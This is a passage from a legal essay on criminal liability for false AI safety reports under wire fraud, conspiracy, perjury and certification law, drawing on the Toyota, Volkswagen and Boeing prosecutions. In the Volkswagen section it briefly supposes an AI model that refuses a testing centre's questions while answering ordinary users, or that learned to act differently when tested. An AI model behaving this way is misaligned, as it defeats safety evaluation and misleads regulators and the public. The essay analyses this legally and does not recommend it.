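The most recent decision, the Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), favoured prosecutors. A painting company had won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, which only passed invoices along for a small fee. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. Stamatios Kousisis, who managed the projects, was sentenced to nearly six years in prison.

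The defendants argued that Pennsylvania's transport department had got what it paid for. Justice Amy Coney Barrett answered that the wire fraud law covers schemes to "obtain" money and does not mention loss. An art collector still obtains a sculpture if she pays a fair price for it. Barrett also cited an 1840 Maine case in which a man who traded away a horse by falsely claiming it was one called "the Charley" was guilty even if his horse was just as good.

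*Kousisis* (2025) removed a defence that had been available in California. In *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reversed a smuggler's wire fraud convictions because, although he had lied to American manufacturers about where their equipment was going, he had paid them the full price. But *Kousisis* left earlier limits on wire fraud in place, and Barrett wrote that a scheme to influence how the government uses its regulatory power is still not wire fraud.

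### When the false sentence leads to a sale

Suppose the customer in the test case makes accounting software and wants a model to sort invoices. The officer emails the false sentence, the customer signs a contract, and the model sorts invoices perfectly. Under *Kousisis*, the officer can be guilty of wire fraud even though the customer lost nothing. The crime is the scheme to defraud, so the officer could also be guilty if the customer read the email and bought from someone else.

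The officer's best defence would be that the biological result was not material. The justices left the test for materiality open. Under the traditional test, a false statement is material if a reasonable person would consider it important in deciding what to do, or if the speaker knew or should have known that the customer would. A company that sorts invoices might not care how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. But if it had sent the developer a questionnaire about tests for dangerous capabilities, the officer would know that the company cared.

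The government proposed a stricter test in *Kousisis*, requiring the lie to concern the essence of the bargain. Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined Barrett's opinion, wrote separately that he doubted the painting company's lie would meet that test, because the contracts were for repairing bridges. He cited an earlier case in which the Court rejected the idea that a supplier of health services automatically commits a material violation by using foreign staplers after agreeing to use American ones.

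Under that test, the invoice contract would be a weak basis for a prosecution. A company that planned to offer the model to the public through its own chatbot would be a more convincing victim. The safeguards would be part of what it was buying, since it might have to answer to its own users and insurers if the model helped someone build a weapon.

Customers' later behaviour would also be evidence of whether the lie was material. Thomas noted that when the government keeps paying a contractor it knows has violated a requirement, this strongly suggests that the requirement was not material. If news of the 40% result came out and every customer renewed its contract, the officer's lawyer would argue that the result was not material either.

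Wire fraud covers half-truths more readily than Section 1001 does after *Thompson*. An officer could therefore be guilty of wire fraud for sending customers the accurate 10% score without mentioning that the tested model refused most biology questions.

The sentence on the company's website is harder to classify. If the officer published it to win or keep paying subscribers, the object of the fraud was their money. If the officer published it to calm journalists while subscriptions continued, the defence could argue that the revenue was an incidental byproduct, as in *Kelly*.

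### When the state only leaves the company alone

On its own, the lie to the state is almost certainly not wire fraud. The Office of Emergency Services pays nothing when it receives the false report. The officer may hope that the state will not ask questions, but being left alone by a regulator is not property, and California doesn't even license frontier models. Any time officials waste on the report is a byproduct of the lie.

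A prosecutor might argue that the company was trying to keep the money it would otherwise have paid as a civil penalty. The Supreme Court held in *Pasquantino v. United States* (2005) that a government's right to collect taxes it is already owed is property. A penalty that no court has imposed is much less like a debt, and deciding whether to seek one is part of regulating.

The other possible argument is that the officer lied to the state so that the company could keep taking its customers' money. In California, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Lew* (1989) is an obstacle to that argument. Lew was an immigration lawyer who submitted false statements to the Labor Department while his clients paid him. The court held that a defendant must intend to get the money from the person deceived, and the department had paid Lew nothing.

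A lie to a regulator can be part of a wire fraud if the company passes it on to buyers. Emanuele Palma, an engineer at Fiat Chrysler, helped calibrate a diesel engine that prosecutors said ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. The company sold more than 100,000 vehicles with the engine, each with a sticker stating that the vehicle met the emissions rules. According to Justia's *United States v. Palma* (2023), buyers said the misleading claims were material to their decisions.

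In 2020 a trial judge relied on *Kelly* to dismiss a charge of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, because Palma had worked on engines and had no role in sales. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal in 2023. Judge Bush stressed in *United States v. Emanuele Palma* that Palma was accused only of joining a conspiracy, and that the indictment tied him to a plan to market the engines using the false results. Palma later pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act, according to the Justice Department, so no jury decided whether he had conspired to defraud the buyers.

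Similarly, the head of an AI company's evaluation team might be part of a scheme to get customers' money, even without ever speaking to a customer, if they falsified a trial for a state filing knowing that the sales team would quote the result.

### Conspiracy to defraud the United States

Section 371 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to "defraud the United States". "Defraud" has a broader meaning here than in wire fraud. *Haas v. Henkel* (1910) involved an official at the Department of Agriculture who had allegedly leaked cotton crop figures to speculators. The Supreme Court held that conspiring to obstruct a department's lawful work was enough to count as conspiring to defraud the United States, even if the government lost no money or property.

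The conspirators still have to be dishonest. In *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), the Court reversed the convictions of people who had circulated leaflets urging men not to register for military service, because they had defied the government openly. Defrauding the government requires "deceit, craft or trickery", or at least dishonest means.

Section 371 carries a maximum prison term of five years. Prosecutors have to prove that there was an agreement and that one of the conspirators did something to carry it out. An officer who acts alone in writing the false sentence and sending it to the Commerce Department's testing centre has therefore not violated Section 371, though Section 1001 would probably apply.

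A safety report usually passes through several people. If an evaluator and a colleague agree to remove the 40% trial from the results so that the centre will think the model is below the threshold, both can be guilty of conspiracy, even if they work for the same company and the centre might notice the gap. Someone who formats the report without knowing about the missing trial has not joined the conspiracy.

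Section 371 may also cover a plan with no false statement. Suppose two employees agree to test a version of the model that refuses biology questions and to let the centre believe it is the version on sale. The score they report is true, which would help them against a charge under Section 1001, but a prosecutor could call the arrangement trickery. Two employees who only agree not to volunteer a bad result would be much harder to convict.

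A conspiracy to defraud the United States must target the federal government. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the defendants were accused of defrauding a Florida electricity cooperative that had a federally guaranteed loan. The Supreme Court held that cheating an organisation that receives federal help is not the same as defrauding the United States. But the convictions could stand if the defendants had conspired to make the cooperative make false statements to a federal agency.

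*Tanner* suggests how a false SB 53 filing might fall under Section 371. If two employees wrote a false incident report for California's Office of Emergency Services, intending the office to pass it on to federal officials, they would have conspired to deceive those officials. They would not have done so if they meant to deceive only the state.

California's own conspiracy law, Section 182 of the Penal Code, is a partial substitute. It covers agreements to commit any crime, so two employees who planned a false filing together could be charged with conspiracy as well as under Section 115. It also covers agreements to obstruct "the due administration of the laws", but California courts have interpreted those words narrowly, so relying on them would be risky in a case about a misleading but accurate report.

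### Toyota

Three product safety prosecutions show how prosecutors choose between these charges. The earliest began with Toyota and Lexus cars that accelerated unintentionally, some because a floor mat trapped the accelerator pedal and others because the pedal stuck. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2014), Toyota tried to limit its floor mat recalls although other models had the same hazard.

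Toyota misled its regulator as well as the public. Attorney General Eric Holder, quoted in Automotive Fleet, said Toyota also gave members of Congress inaccurate facts. But prosecutors based the criminal case on the deception of buyers, and in March 2014 charged the company with one count of wire fraud for having "defrauded U.S. consumers into purchasing its products".

Lincoln Daily News reported that prosecutors had used wire fraud to work around auto safety law. Congress had added criminal penalties to that law only in 2000, and people expected cases under it to be difficult. Holder called the approach "appropriately creative". It also met wire fraud's requirement that the scheme target money or property, since the buyers had paid for the cars.

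Toyota admitted misleading consumers and agreed to pay $1.2 billion, according to the Justice Department. It also agreed to let an independent monitor oversee its public statements and its reporting of safety problems. In return, prosecutors deferred the charge for three years, and a judge dismissed it in 2017. Prosecutors charged no individuals when they announced the agreement, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges*. No Toyota employee went to prison over the case.

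An AI developer could face the same charge if it told customers after an accident that it had fixed the cause, while its engineers knew other models had the same fault.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

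Prosecutors charged Volkswagen with a single conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud against customers and violate the Clean Air Act, so one count covered the deception of both the regulator and the buyers. They also charged it with obstruction, because employees had destroyed documents, and with importing cars by means of false statements. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to all three counts and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

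Two employees pleaded guilty and went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months although he had cooperated with prosecutors. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators about the cars, received seven years. Other managers whom American prosecutors charged stayed in Germany, which does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced two of them to prison.

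If engineers trained an AI model to refuse the federal testing centre's questions while answering ordinary users, the model would closely resemble Volkswagen's software, and Section 371 would apply. If the model had learned to behave differently under testing without anyone intending it, there would be no agreement and so no conspiracy, but the company would still have to be careful about what it said once its staff found out.

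### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, was deciding what training pilots would need. Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, had told the group that MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed conditions. In November 2016 he learned in a simulator that it also worked at low speeds, and he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

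Prosecutors alleged that Forkner then kept the change from the FAA, which left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. The charge fit Section 371 well because the alleged deception had influenced the FAA's decision about training. Boeing agreed to a deferred prosecution agreement worth more than $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal fine. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the families of people who died $500 million.

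Four counts of wire fraud against Forkner reached the jury. They alleged that he had deceived the FAA to obtain money for Boeing from airlines that bought the plane. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far MCAS had changed and that prosecutors were making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him on all four counts after less than two hours.

The case was difficult partly because the message, though it sounds like a confession, includes the word "unknowingly". That means he had believed his earlier statements when he made them, so they were not lies. Prosecutors had to prove that he later chose to hide what he had learned in order to get the airlines' money. No one else at Boeing faced charges over what the company told the FAA.

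The company's case lasted much longer. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 a judge rejected the deal, partly because of its terms for choosing an independent monitor. In May 2025 the government agreed instead to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families. The judge dismissed the case that November. He doubted that this served the public interest but concluded that he could not refuse.

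### Why companies paid more often than individuals were convicted

All three companies paid, as did Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary, which pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $300 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fiat Chrysler Engineer Must Face Emissions Conspiracy Charge* (2023). Cruise also paid over its crash report. In the cases described here, American courts convicted only three of these companies' employees: Liang, Schmidt and Palma. Because these are prominent cases that ended in settlements or trials, they don't show how often prosecutors succeed. But the difference in outcomes between companies and employees has a legal explanation.

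A company is criminally responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work if they mean at least partly to benefit it. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that a senior manager knew about the lie. A company also has good reason to settle, since it can lose government contracts if convicted. An individual has more to gain from a trial, and prosecutors have to prove what that person knew and intended.

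American courts convicted three employees, all of whom had worked on the deception or presented it to regulators. All three pleaded guilty, and none was a chief executive. American prosecutors also charged Volkswagen's former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but he remained in Germany and never stood trial in the United States.

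## What a signature under penalty of perjury adds

A perjury clause makes an officer sign a report, which should help prosecutors who can show that a company lied but can't show who lied. The clause might also warn the officer that lying is a crime, make them more honest, or make them afraid of prison. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, and some of them don't require an oath.

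### A name on the report

Suppose an evaluator knows that novices completed 40% of the steps, and a policy manager knows that the limit is 25%. A third employee, who knows neither figure, copies "Testing found the model below threshold" from last year's report into this year's. The new report is false, but nobody has lied, even though the company's employees together know enough to see the error.

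Courts disagree about whether a prosecutor can add these pieces together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. A federal appeals court let the jury treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, because a company could otherwise escape the law by dividing up information. In 2010, in a civil case about false claims for government money, another appeals court refused to combine employees' innocent knowledge into guilty knowledge on the company's part. The later ruling fits lying better, because a lie needs someone who knows that the statement is false. Even if a court did combine employees' knowledge, it could convict only the company.

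A signature under penalty of perjury gives one person a reason to gather the information behind a report. Under California's perjury law, an officer who swears to something without knowing whether it is true can be as guilty as one who knows it is false, so the officer should ask for the trial results before signing. If a false report still goes out, investigators can start by asking what the signer read.

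The signer can still rely on subordinates. An officer whose head of evaluations reported a 15% score, and who had no reason to doubt it, honestly believes the sentence. Large companies often formalise this reliance for their accounts by having managers sign internal statements, called sub-certifications, before the finance chief signs the public one. If an internal statement gives the score as 40%, the officer loses the defence of honest belief. If it gives 15%, prosecutors should look at the manager who wrote it.

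A signature also does not prove that the officer deliberately avoided learning the truth. The Congressional Research Service quotes a federal appeals court as saying that judges should instruct a jury on deliberate ignorance only if the defendant denies knowledge and the evidence suggests a "charade of ignorance".

Most of this would work without an oath. The amended SB 1047 still required a senior officer's signature. In California, the oath adds a greater risk for anyone who signs without checking that the statement is true.

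### Officers who certify company accounts

After Enron collapsed, Congress adopted a similar requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 1350 of Title 18 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that its financial reports fairly present its condition. According to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes Oxley Statute*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 for doing so willfully. By comparison, perjury in California carries up to four years.

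Richard Scrushy, who founded the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for falsely certifying a company's accounts. Two former executives, William Owens and Weston Smith, pleaded guilty to certification offences and other crimes in 2003, and a grand jury then charged Scrushy with three certification counts as well as fraud. Former finance chiefs testified that he had directed the fraud, while he argued that they had hidden it from him. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him of all charges. His signature identified him as the person who had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false.

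Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* saw the Sarbanes-Oxley charge as a variation on ordinary fraud. They thought it would probably have added one more guilty count to the conviction of Bernard Ebbers, the WorldCom chief executive. A perjury charge against an AI officer would be similar, since the evidence needed to prove it would usually also prove that the officer had knowingly filed a false document.

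Prosecutors have seldom used Section 1350 since. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used to Give Sarbanes-Oxley Teeth* (2012), an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, relayed one explanation, that the government began to doubt it could win complex financial cases after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in 2009.

The SEC enforces a parallel certification rule through civil cases. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025) reports that over two decades the overwhelming majority of the SEC's actions under that rule named officers of smaller listed companies, and almost none named officers of the largest. This is a bad sign for AI certification, because the officers signing for frontier developers would mostly work for very large companies.

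An officer might also refuse to sign. In December 2002 the Justice Department told Senator Joe Biden, the main author of the certification crime, that it could prosecute executives who willfully failed to file. Biden (2003) published the letter in the Congressional Record, in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*. A perjury clause does not punish refusal. If an officer had refused to sign SB 1047's certification, the company would have faced at most a civil case over the missing document. Even so, the state would have known from the missing certificate which company to investigate.

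New York's financial regulator handles this problem better. Banks, insurers and other companies it licenses must certify each year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. Since 2023 the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer have both had to sign. A company that has not complied must instead file a written acknowledgment of its failures and a timetable for fixing them, so its officers can sign without lying.

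The New York certificate has no perjury clause, but the regulator still penalises false certificates. In 2021 National Securities Corporation, a brokerage firm, paid $3 million in a settlement over failings that included falsely certifying its compliance. A perjury charge would instead be brought against the person who signed the certificate.

### Warning the signer

A signer who reads the words "under penalty of perjury" learns that a lie would be a crime. California prosecutors don't have to prove that the signer knew this to convict them of perjury, under the definition of willfulness that Andreessen Horowitz took from the state's jury instructions. The warning would matter more in a federal prosecution under Section 1001, where the government has to prove that the defendant knew that lying was unlawful. An officer who had sworn to the same statement in a state filing a week earlier would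 have a hard time claiming ignorance.

A printed warning would add nearly as much as a signature under penalty of perjury. Many federal forms state above the signature line that false statements are punishable under Section 1001, and New York makes it a misdemeanour to lie on state forms that carry such a notice. SB 53's reporting forms could cite Section 115, California's felony of filing a false document, without requiring an oath. The warning would add little, because a jury is unlikely to believe that a senior officer with a legal department thought it was lawful to lie to the state.

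### Do oaths make people more honest?

The best-known evidence that a signature changes behaviour comes from a 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and four colleagues, but it has not held up. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their own scores and travel expenses. Those who signed an honesty statement at the top of the form cheated less than those who signed at the bottom. In a third experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed first reported driving about 2,400 more miles than those who signed last, which seemed more honest because drivers have a reason to report low mileage. Governments tried moving the signature to the top of their own forms.

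Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), including all five original authors, retested the claim in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*. They ran six studies with 5,794 people, including a 1,235-person repeat of the first laboratory experiment. Signing first made no detectable difference in any of them. They also reported that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by more than 15,000 miles before the experiment began.

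The journal published its *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* in September 2021. *Clusterfake*, a post on Data Colada, a blog that investigates research data, states that the insurance data were fabricated, though the bloggers did not know for sure by whom. It also disputes the first laboratory experiment.

That episode was about where on a form people sign. A legislator considering a perjury clause needs to know whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues expressly made no claim about that. *Collective Honesty?*, a small study, found that 2 of 20 people who signed an honesty statement over-reported their scores, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. If one more signer had over-reported, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

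In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2021) tested people more like corporate officers. Students at a leading French business school saw a die roll and reported it to a partner, who then chose a number that determined both payments. If the partner chose the true number, each received 20 tokens. A successful lie paid the student 21 and the partner 15 in one version, and paid each of them 30 in the other. Before the game, the experimenters invited some of the students to sign a "solemn oath" to tell the truth, and everyone they invited signed.

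About a third of the students who took no oath told the lie that hurt their partner, and the oath cut this by roughly 70%. When the lie benefited both players, 79% of the students without an oath told it, and the oath reduced that by only 14%, which was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test a lie like a false safety report, which helps the officer's colleagues and shareholders but puts strangers at risk. An officer who thinks mainly about the company may behave more like the students whose lie helped both players.

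The largest test is by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), whose preprint is titled *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*. They paid 21,506 people in Britain and the United States small amounts to sort numbers, then asked them to report their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Participants could under-report without penalty. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 21 oaths or no oath.

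| Group | Share of true income reported | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain oath to "provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Oath naming the task, "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points over no oath. The plain oath was not among them. The oath that named the task did best, especially when people had to retype it instead of ticking a box. One that began "I am an honest person" did little. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, the peer-reviewed version by Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, reports the same main results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* also found a slight average reduction in cheating across its studies, though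 in one of them the oath increased it.

These results are a poor guide to how a company officer would behave. The average participant earned 49 pence, so lying could save about 17 pence, whereas a false safety report might protect a product worth billions. Participants lied alone and within minutes, while an officer would have weeks to find a justification, with help from lawyers and colleagues. The researchers also deliberately left out punishment, so the study measures only the effect of a promise. An oath probably makes officers more honest, but nobody has measured by how much.

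The finding about wording is more useful, though tentative, because none of the tailored oaths reliably beat the plain one after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. It fits the legal problem, since a precise statement is also easier to prove false. "The highest completion rate in any trial of this model was 40%" leaves an officer less room for self-deception than a promise that the company complied with its framework. Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, made a similar recommendation in IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). He thought oaths might be especially useful where employees report information that is hard to verify, as in most AI safety testing.

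### Is perjury rarely charged?

Brookings gave no figures for its claim that prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and even a reliable count would be hard to interpret.

A count of perjury charges leaves out many punished lies. A person who lies under oath to a federal agency may instead face a Section 1001 charge, which is easier to prove. A defendant who lies during a federal case may receive a longer sentence for the original crime without a perjury charge. California taxpayers sign their returns under penalty of perjury, but the state can prosecute a false return under a separate tax felony instead.

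The number of opportunities to lie matters too. Californians file more than 15 million personal income tax returns a year, so even if prosecutors charged 1,000 people with perjury over them, that would be fewer than one for every 15,000 returns. SB 1047 would have produced a handful of certificates a year, each signed by a senior officer of a company that journalists, rivals and state officials watch closely. The general rate of perjury charges is a poor guide to what would happen to one of those officers if a lie came out.

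The record of Section 1350 is a better guide, since it also concerns senior officers who sign for large companies, and it supports Brookings. The law carries a maximum sentence of 20 years but has produced few cases, and the most prominent trial ended in acquittal. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Even if a perjury conviction could bring one more year in prison than a conviction for filing a false document, the extra year would deter few officers who expected not to be caught.

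### The costs critics named

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would pad certificates with remote risks. A legislature could limit this without dropping the oath by asking for the result of each test instead of "the nature and magnitude" of possible harms.

The firm also argued that startups would need expensive outside lawyers, while large companies already had "armies of lawyers". SB 1047's $100 million training threshold removes most of this concern. If outside lawyers charged $1 million to check a certificate, that would be at most 1% of what the developer had spent on training. The firm replied that some startups do spend $100 million on training, and that the bill also covered companies that merely modified someone else's model. Brookings thought the second point was based on a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. The bill's yearly outside audit would probably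 have cost more than the signature.

The firm also complained that, to its knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify their products' risks under penalty of perjury before release. That may be right, but companies already make similar promises about some software. The Food and Drug Administration requires a company seeking clearance for a medical device, including diagnostic software, to certify that it believes its submission is truthful and omits no material fact. The certificate is unsworn, but lying in it is a crime under Section 1001.

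Californians also routinely sign tax returns and driver's licence applications (Wiener's examples), voter registration forms and written evidence for court cases under penalty of perjury. The state requires this even of people without a lawyer. It is hard to see why a chief technology officer should face a lighter duty when reporting a test of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons. The strongest counterargument is that a taxpayer swears to known facts, while SB 1047's June draft would also have required predictions.

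The most serious of these objections is the risk of politically motivated prosecution. California has 58 elected district attorneys, and one of them might target an unpopular AI company. A perjury case can do a lot of damage before an appeal is decided, as it did to Roger Hedgecock, the mayor of San Diego. He resigned in 1985 after a jury convicted him, mostly over his financial disclosure statements. Five years later, when his term would already have ended, the California Supreme Court reversed the perjury convictions because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether the errors were material.

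Without the oath, a district attorney who wanted to charge an officer over a trivial error could still use Section 115, which would be more convenient than perjury. The corroboration rule and the materiality requirement make perjury the safer charge for an honest signer.

### How anyone would find out

A prosecutor cannot tell from the report alone that a test result is false. The officer in the test case would be caught only if someone compared the statement with the company's records. That might happen after an accident, in a lawsuit that forced the company to hand over documents, or during an outside audit like the one SB 1047 would have required. The person most likely to expose the false result is an employee who ran the trial.

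California employees whom SB 53 does not protect are partly covered by an older law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against workers who tell a government agency or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, which would include a false filing with the state, sworn or not. A perjury clause would make the violation easier for an engineer to recognise, since most people know that lying under oath is a crime and few have heard of Section 115.

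SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. This could help prosecutors prove what an officer knew, which they failed to do in Scrushy's case. If an evaluator reported through the channel that novices had completed 40% of the steps, the company would have a dated record that its officers had received the figure. An officer who later signed "below threshold" could not easily blame the evaluation team.

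Employees of listed companies can also report lies to investors to the SEC, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Such an award could make an engineer rich, whereas California pays nothing for reporting perjury. A rational informant with evidence of both perjury and a lie to investors would probably go to the SEC first.

A required signature can also turn some of the people asked to sign into informants. Weston Smith, the former HealthSouth finance chief, has said that he at first refused to certify the company's false accounts in August 2002, weeks after Sarbanes-Oxley became law. He gave in and signed, but the following March he went to federal prosecutors, and the fraud was exposed within days. Although the certification charge against Scrushy failed, the duty to certify had helped turn one of his own executives against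 the scheme. A perjury clause on AI safety reports might similarly lead an officer who is asked to swear to a false result to report it instead.
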